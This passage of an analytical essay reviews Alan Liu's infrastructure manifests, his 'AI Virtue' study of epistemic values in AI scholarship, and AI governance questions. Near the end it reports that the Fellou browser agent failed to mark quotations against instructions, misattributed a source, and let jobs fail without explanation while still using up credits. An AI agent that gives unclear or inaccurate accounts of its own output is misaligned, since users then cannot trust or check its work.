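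Liu's energy figure is wrong by a much wider margin. He puts the electricity for writing about 100 pages of text and notes at 1,500 joules, citing a table in the volume's chapter on energy, Cha and Miller's *Digital Humanities and the Energetics of Big Data*. The table lists 30 to 100 kilojoules for producing one digital page. A hundred pages would therefore take 3 to 10 million joules, 2,000 to nearly 7,000 times Liu's figure.

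The number may have come from a measurement described in a note in the same chapter. Ian Miller found that his laptop used about 1.5 kilojoules, or 1,500 joules, in five minutes of typing. The table also mistakenly lists the energy used to copy a digital page as under 100 kilojoules. The calculation behind that entry comes to about 80 joules, and Liu quotes the entry in joules. Cha and Miller describe their estimates as back-of-the-envelope, so even the corrected total is rough.

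Despite the error, the manifest still shows that Liu's flights used far more energy than his laptop. He reports about 222 gallons of jet fuel for conference trips related to his infrastructure research. At roughly 130 million joules a gallon, that is nearly 3,000 times the upper estimate for the writing. But adding up the electricity entries from many such forms would give a meaningless total.

Smithies's *Infrastructure Manifest (v. 1.0)*, also for the introduction, gives the same figures as Liu's, which are 1,500 joules, 95 percent and 50 percent. It also lists Smithies as director of the Transcriptions Center, which is Liu's center in Santa Barbara. Smithies evidently started from Liu's form and did not change everything. He did revise other entries. Unlike Liu, he reports using shadow libraries, mainly for digital copies of books he had already bought with research funds. Copying can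 be legitimate, and Borda, Burrows and colleagues, in their *Infrastructure Manifest (v. 1.0)*, credit Smithies when they reuse his text on materials. The editors suggest a shared library of such information to save everyone the work. It would also spread mistakes like the one about the Transcriptions Center unless somebody checked the entries first.

Liu also omits text-analysis tools, declaring only a corpus linguistics tool, although the introduction reports topic modeling and cluster analysis of the chapters and includes a diagram made with the text-analysis program Lexos. Smithies declares none either. Pawlicka-Deger, who did not file a manifest for the introduction, may have run the analysis, or the editors may have regarded it as work on the whole book. The instructions allow for such gaps because they let authors decide what to report and how.

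Authors used that freedom very differently. In his *Infrastructure Manifest (v. 1.0)*, Kyle Booten marks land, materials and energy "Not Applicable," but describes in detail the grocery store counter that served as his standing desk. He also adds a row for the academic job that obliges him to write without direct pay. A blank energy row does not mean that a chapter took no energy, so the forms are better evidence of what each author thought worth declaring than of what they used. The editors present the forms partly in this way.

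Better reporting would need a common method and outside checking. LaTeX Ninja's *Guesstimating Environmental Impacts of LLM Workflows* (2026), a blog post about large language models in research, argues that digital humanists do not really practice carbon reporting and should start now. The manifests are a start, but Liu's energy entry suggests that even a careful scholar who has the right table can get the number badly wrong.

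### Filling in the form for a chatbot

At least seven of the 25 manifests, including those of Liu, Smithies, Booten and Jacob, declare no generative AI tool. This is weak evidence about whether their authors used one, because the form has no row for AI and its tools section, like the rest of the form, is discretionary. An author who wanted to declare a commercial chatbot would need information from the provider or its suppliers for some entries. The table below, which is illustrative and does not come from the volume, separates those entries from the ones a user could make.

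| Row of the form | What a user could enter | What only the provider or its suppliers could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The user's home or office | The data centers that handled the user's requests |
| Materials | The user's laptop or phone | The number and type of chips, and how often the provider replaces them |
| Energy | Electricity for the user's own device | Electricity for training the model and answering requests |
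| Labor | Time spent writing prompts and checking answers | Who labeled data and rated answers, and on what pay |
| Research content | Documents the user uploaded | The training data and the terms on which the provider obtained it |
| Tools and platforms | The product's name and the dates of use | The exact model version and any hidden instructions or filters |
| High-performance computing | That the chatbot needs it | The size of the computing clusters and the share serving this product |

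The user can complete most of the columns. Only the user can rate satisfaction, and the user can usually learn from the terms of service whether the product is proprietary. The user can name the company as the control point, but may not know which cloud host or chip supplier the company depends on. A provider might publish some of the information in the right-hand column, and the user could then copy it into the form.

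Energy use would still be hard to report even if the provider cooperated. Cha and Miller report that the main data center of Naver, a South Korean technology company, uses 156,875 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. A chatbot company could publish a similar total, but to calculate a figure for one conversation, it would have to decide how to divide up the energy used to train the model and run idle servers. Different choices would give very different answers. Readers could catch Liu's mistake because Cha and Miller had published their table and the calculations behind it. They could check a chatbot entry this way only if the provider published its method along with the number.

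## What the program says about AI and its governance

### AI in the edited volume

AI has a small place in *Critical Infrastructure Studies and Digital Humanities*. Language models come up in the introduction, where Liu and his fellow editors draw on actor-network theory, in which Latour and others treat people and things as acting together. They argue that both authors and assemblages, meaning working combinations of people and tools, "know" things. Their examples of what can be part of an assemblage range from bodies, pens and index cards to the internet and large language models.

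The quotation marks around "know" are in the original, which does not develop the point. The point usefully shifts attention from whether a chatbot understands anything to how a scholar, a chatbot and a library produce an article together. But a language model, unlike an index card, can make up a reference, and crediting the whole assemblage with the knowledge does not settle who has to answer for the mistake.

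The volume discusses AI more concretely in its chapter on India, *What's Missing*, in which Dodd and Parmar ask whom the builders of India's digital systems are building for. Only about 500 of the world's at least 7,000 languages appear online, where English and Chinese dominate. India has 29 languages with over a million native speakers each, yet none was among the ten most used online in 2023. Developers train language models mainly on internet text, so the models inherit the imbalance. At the time, India had the second-largest share of ChatGPT's users, 7.1 percent compared with 15.1 percent for the United States.

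In 2022 the Indian government launched Bhashini, a language database to which citizens can donate voice recordings. AI4Bharat, a project at the technology institute IIT Madras, had collected over 21 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Indian-language text. That is about 4 percent of the roughly 500 billion tokens used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, according to a commentary that Dodd and Parmar quote. Dodd and Parmar suggest that digital humanities courses could help crowdsource more text. They also distrust the state that would use the data, because India imposed 84 internet shutdowns in 2022, more than any other country.

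These figures are three or four years old, and Dodd and Parmar did not test any model in an Indian language. The figures are a reason to think a chatbot might serve a Bengali speaker badly, but they don't measure how badly today's chatbots do. In their summary, Liu and his co-editors overstate the case by writing that developers train the models "almost exclusively" on English. The example fits Star's relational axiom, because the same chatbot can be a convenience for one person and an obstacle for another. It does not fit the editors' stronger claim that a system fails some people because it works for others, since adding Bengali text need not make a model worse in English.

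Liu and his fellow editors used machine learning to try other chapter arrangements, and thought of the software as a possible "fourth editor." For the topic modeling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, they asked for 50 topics from nineteen chapters. One topic, with words such as "platform," "software" and "institutional," linked four chapters that the editors had spread over all three parts. They kept their own arrangement but wondered whether they had unconsciously suppressed some of the similarities. Fifty topics is a lot for so few documents, and the editors acknowledged that a proper test would need many more settings. They still think online books might one day offer readers a choice of computed chapter orders.

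In the online edition, a notice under Dodd and Parmar's chapter forbids using the publication to train AI technologies. The University of Minnesota holds the copyright, so the publisher probably wrote the notice. It fits poorly with the editors' support for computational analysis of copyrighted texts, and with the cleaned copy of the chapters they provide for readers to analyze. Fitting a topic model to that copy is machine learning, but it is unclear from the notice whether this counts as training AI.

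### How scholars write about AI

In *AI Virtue* (2026), Liu asks what will count as "good" knowledge in the age of generative AI. He posted the article as a preprint in July, and the journal *Modern Fiction Studies* has accepted it for a 2027 issue. He does not present it as critical infrastructure studies, but it continues the program's interest in how institutions come to trust a technology.

Liu uses writing as his historical model for AI. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who objected that writing would give learners only the appearance of wisdom. In medieval England, people needed centuries to develop the practices, institutions and laws that let them trust written records. Liu expects AI to become normal much faster, but he agrees with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that effective use may lag a decade or more behind invention. He also thinks norms for AI will form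 only if society has a common framework for evaluating it.

To find out how scholars evaluate AI now, Liu collected 553 English-language journal articles from 2024 with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in their titles. Of these, 227 were the highly cited articles in Web of Science, a commercial index of journals, and 326 came from its arts and humanities index. He needed the second group because the first contained no arts and humanities articles when he searched in February 2025. He made a topic model of the full texts in each group, and 22 topics worked best for both. The highly cited articles were mostly about healthcare, business, education and policy, while the others covered subjects such as writing instruction, philosophy, music and religion. He then read a sample of the articles most closely tied to each topic.

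Liu found that authors jump between individual users, AI tools, institutions and society as a whole without connecting them. One article proposes a system for diagnosing breast cancer in developing countries. It describes overworked doctors and anxious patients, then switches to an impersonal account of the neural network. Another article reports that students use AI writing tools partly for fun, but also criticizes "racial technocapitalism." Liu accepts that both viewpoints are needed but thinks the article does not connect them.

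The finding is Liu's interpretation of a sample of articles. The topic models helped him choose what to read, but he did not count the jumps or compare the articles with writing about another technology. Medical papers normally open with patients and move on to methods, whether or not they involve AI, so the shift in the breast cancer article may reflect the form of a scientific paper. Its two halves are also clearly linked, since the software is supposed to help the doctors.

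Liu acknowledges the collection's limits. He had to download and prepare the articles by hand, so he searched only titles and a single year. He left out preprints, where technical researchers often publish first. He used Web of Science because his university did not provide its main competitor, Elsevier's Scopus. That detail belongs in an infrastructure manifest, because a library subscription partly determined which scholarship he could study.

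Liu wants the levels connected because he expects AI to rearrange them. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced "agent teams," in which one session of its model Claude assigns tasks to others that work separately and exchange messages. Some start-ups have a few people directing many such agents. Liu suspects that the working methods of AI teams will change how people behave in human teams. This is close to his 2016 argument that technology carries an organization's beliefs, although here he takes the idea from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. His suspicion cannot be tested with the articles from 2024. He relies on company documentation, journalism and consultants' forecasts for information about agents, and he calls much of the talk about new forms of organization hype.

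### A vocabulary of epistemic values

Liu considers two ways of building a common framework. The first is to describe AI as part of an assemblage, as Latour, Hughes and many others would. He chooses the second, which he considers better suited to evaluating AI. It comes from virtue epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what makes someone a good knower. Liu uses "epistemic values" to mean all the qualities by which people judge knowledge or knowers to be good, such as "accurate," "transparent," "open-minded" or "creative."

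Liu gives little reason for choosing a vocabulary of values, but a good one is that it at least lets people name what they are arguing about. A description of an assemblage can show how a doctor, a hospital and a diagnostic program depend on one another, but not whether the diagnosis is good enough to act on. The relational method in infrastructure studies has a similar gap.

Liu knows of no complete list of epistemic values. The philosopher Rik Peels offers seventeen, including coherence, insight and trust among peers. The editors had cited Peels in the 2026 introduction, where they argued that such values are always social values too. Liu sorts some examples into a rationalist group (accurate, reproducible, transparent) and a non-rationalist one (caring, playful, creative), but the interesting words fit neither group.

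Liu's main example is the word "predictive," which he places ambiguously between "predictable" and "generative" and compares to the trickster figures of Native American myth. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and this process can produce text that nobody has written before. People praise a weather model for being predictive but criticize a novel for being predictable. Two people could therefore agree that a chatbot is predictive but disagree about whether that makes it good.

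"Creative" is harder to classify because people apply it to persons, products and whole industries. Liu wants scholars to watch for new uses of such words, including favorable words for what now seem to be faults. Several researchers he cites have argued that a chatbot's false statements, usually called hallucinations, are closer to "confabulation," the human habit of filling gaps with a plausible story. The suggestion makes sense for fiction, but replacing a missing test result with a plausible story in a patient's medical record is dangerous, so any norm built on this vocabulary would have to specify where it applies.

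### Mapping the words

Liu published a digital kit with the article so that others can search for epistemic values in his collection. It includes word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. A reader starts with a known value, looks at the words with the most similar lists, and repeats the search with any new values among them. "Responsibly" leads to "honestly," for example, and then to "creatively." The result is a glossary. Liu hopes that scholars can eventually sort such words into groups that represent norms.

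Liu demonstrates the kit on creativity. "Creative" occurs about 144 times per 100,000 words in the arts and humanities articles, more than twice as often as in the highly cited ones. "Innovation" is more common in the highly cited articles, with 246 occurrences per 100,000 words compared with 79 in the arts and humanities articles. He expected this, since business writers often use "innovation" where an artist would speak of creativity. Less predictably, "god" is among the five words that most often accompany "creative" in the arts and humanities articles.

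These patterns lead Liu to ask how people, AI and organizations can be creative together, which he thinks is a more meaningful question than whether AI is creative. Although he sets aside assemblage theory as a way to judge AI, he still needs it to describe the combination of people, AI and organizations he is judging.

Liu draws his boldest inference from the word "generative," which has "capable" and "ability" as near neighbors in his word embedding. He suggests that creativity, once a matter of genius, may be merging with ordinary capability, and that people might someday speak of "generatives" as they now speak of "creatives." He would welcome this if it made creativity a more democratic ideal. But writers constantly say that generative AI is "capable of" something or has "the ability to" do it, and this habit alone could put the words close together. Liu also started with a ready-made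 embedding and adjusted it to his articles, so some neighbors may come from the general English it was first trained on.

Word embeddings are also limited as evidence of norms because opposites such as "accurate" and "inaccurate" often appear in similar contexts and can end up close together. If "transparent" is close to "accountable," authors may be demanding both qualities, promising both or complaining that both are missing. The map helps a researcher find relevant passages, but the researcher has to read them to learn what anyone has accepted as a standard.

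### Creativity, jobs and AGI

Liu discusses AI's effect on creative work by drawing on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinatory creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity investigates the possibilities of an existing style or field, like a driver trying a smaller road. Transformative creativity, like building a new road, changes the field itself so that people can think things they could not have thought before.

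Liu expects generative AI to take over jobs that depend on combinatory creativity. He thinks people and AI will share exploratory work, with AI agents becoming more independent. The highest rewards will presumably go to people capable of transformative creativity, which he describes as "still usually thought to be outside the reach of AI". He reports this as a common opinion and does not test it against anything an AI system has produced.

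Mathematics would be a good test because other people can check the result. When an AI system settles an open problem, the kind of creativity involved depends on the proof, not on how difficult or famous the problem was. A proof that applies known methods where nobody had applied them before is exploratory in Boden's sense, while one that introduces a way of thinking the existing methods did not allow is transformative. Mathematicians would have to study the argument to decide, and they might disagree, because Boden's line between exploring a field and changing it is not sharp. One clear transformative case would be enough to contradict the division of labor that Liu expects.

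Liu allows for such a change only with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "if ever it can" arise. He suggests that AGI may be "the ultimate myth," and elsewhere jokes that the letters could stand for artificial garbage in-and-out. He does not define AGI, argue that it is impossible, or discuss whether people could keep control of it. He ties transformative creativity to AGI without explaining why a system would need general intelligence to transform one field.

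### Who is rewarded and who answers for mistakes

Liu's main question about governance goes back to the first days of ChatGPT. In *Theses on Large Language Models and ‘Good’ Writing*, Liu (2022) predicted that society would soon have to decide which qualities of good writing it could hand over to language models, and that people would then be "recognized, rewarded, and held responsible" for the rest. The following June, in the speech *What is Good Writing in the Age of ChatGPT?* (2023), he asked graduating English majors what good writing is now. The 2026 article grew out of that speech.

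By 2026 Liu had widened the question from writing to all knowledge work. He asks who will get the rewards of using AI and who will bear responsibility for it, and which governments, companies or other institutions will decide. He connects this to his vocabulary by treating a job as a bundle of epistemic values. For example, an editor has to be accurate, objective and thorough, and an investigative journalist must also be ethical and brave. If an employer decides that software is accurate enough to replace the editor, that judgment about knowledge is also a decision about the editor's salary.

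Responsibility is harder to delegate to an AI than work is. If a newspaper uses a chatbot for fact-checking and the chatbot misses a libel, the newspaper cannot discipline it. Someone at the newspaper or the AI company has to answer for the libel, and Liu does not propose a rule for deciding who.

The only AI policy Liu cites as an example comes from his own university system, the University of California (UC). In a footnote, he describes the UC Academic Senate's *Report of the Academic Senate Workgroup on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as advising a "center-periphery" policy that balances a central framework against the norms of the disciplines. The report covers teaching, research, admissions and the care of data, and the Senate's Academic Council, a faculty body, endorsed it unanimously in December 2025. The policy suits Liu's wish to connect different levels, since a philosophy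 department and a medical school could apply shared principles in different ways. He does not assess the policy or discuss what should happen when a department's norms conflict with the central framework.

Liu proposes no law, audit or safety regime for AI. He says he does not have "the whole-society answer" and offers only the intellectual part of a framework. He adds that technical benchmarks, the stock market and the media will also contribute to it. He does not list regulators, although policy was one of the topics in his collection of articles. The omission is odd because people learned to trust writing, his own example, with the help of institutions and laws. A better vocabulary could help a legislator define "transparent," but someone would still have to write the requirement and check that companies met it.

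He also says little in the article about who owns AI, apart from discussing how platforms degrade as they pursue profit. Anyone writing an infrastructure manifest for an AI system would face that question early, in the control-point column. Ownership matters because the company that owns a model can change its behavior or withdraw it, regardless of the values a university has adopted.

### Trying out an AI agent

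Liu's most practical remarks on AI come from a test he ran in October 2025. In *Humanities Definitions Research Project* (2025), he asked Fellou, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, to collect 100 definitions of the humanities or statements about their purpose. The agent planned the search, visited websites and databases, and put its results in a spreadsheet. Liu was impressed by how it structured the work and reported its progress. In a post to the Humanist mailing list, *Using agentic AI for research tasks* (2025), he called such tools potentially very useful for exploring material with no clear boundaries.

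Fellou mixed quotations with paraphrases and did not reliably mark which was which, even after Liu told it to. It credited a university humanities center with a definition that the center had quoted from an act of Congress. Fourteen of the entries came from a single essay. Fellou did not show which language model it was using at any given moment, and some complex jobs failed without explanation but still used up the credits needed to run them. Liu also wanted to be able to block the agent from particular websites and from files on his computer before it started.

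This was one new user's experience of one product, and he did not compare it with a search by a human assistant. He judged the entries he inspected essentially accurate but did not report how many he had checked. Still, the complaints are more useful for governance than the word maps, because each describes something a buyer could request. A university could refuse to license an agent unless it marked quotations, named the model behind each answer and let users bar it from chosen files.
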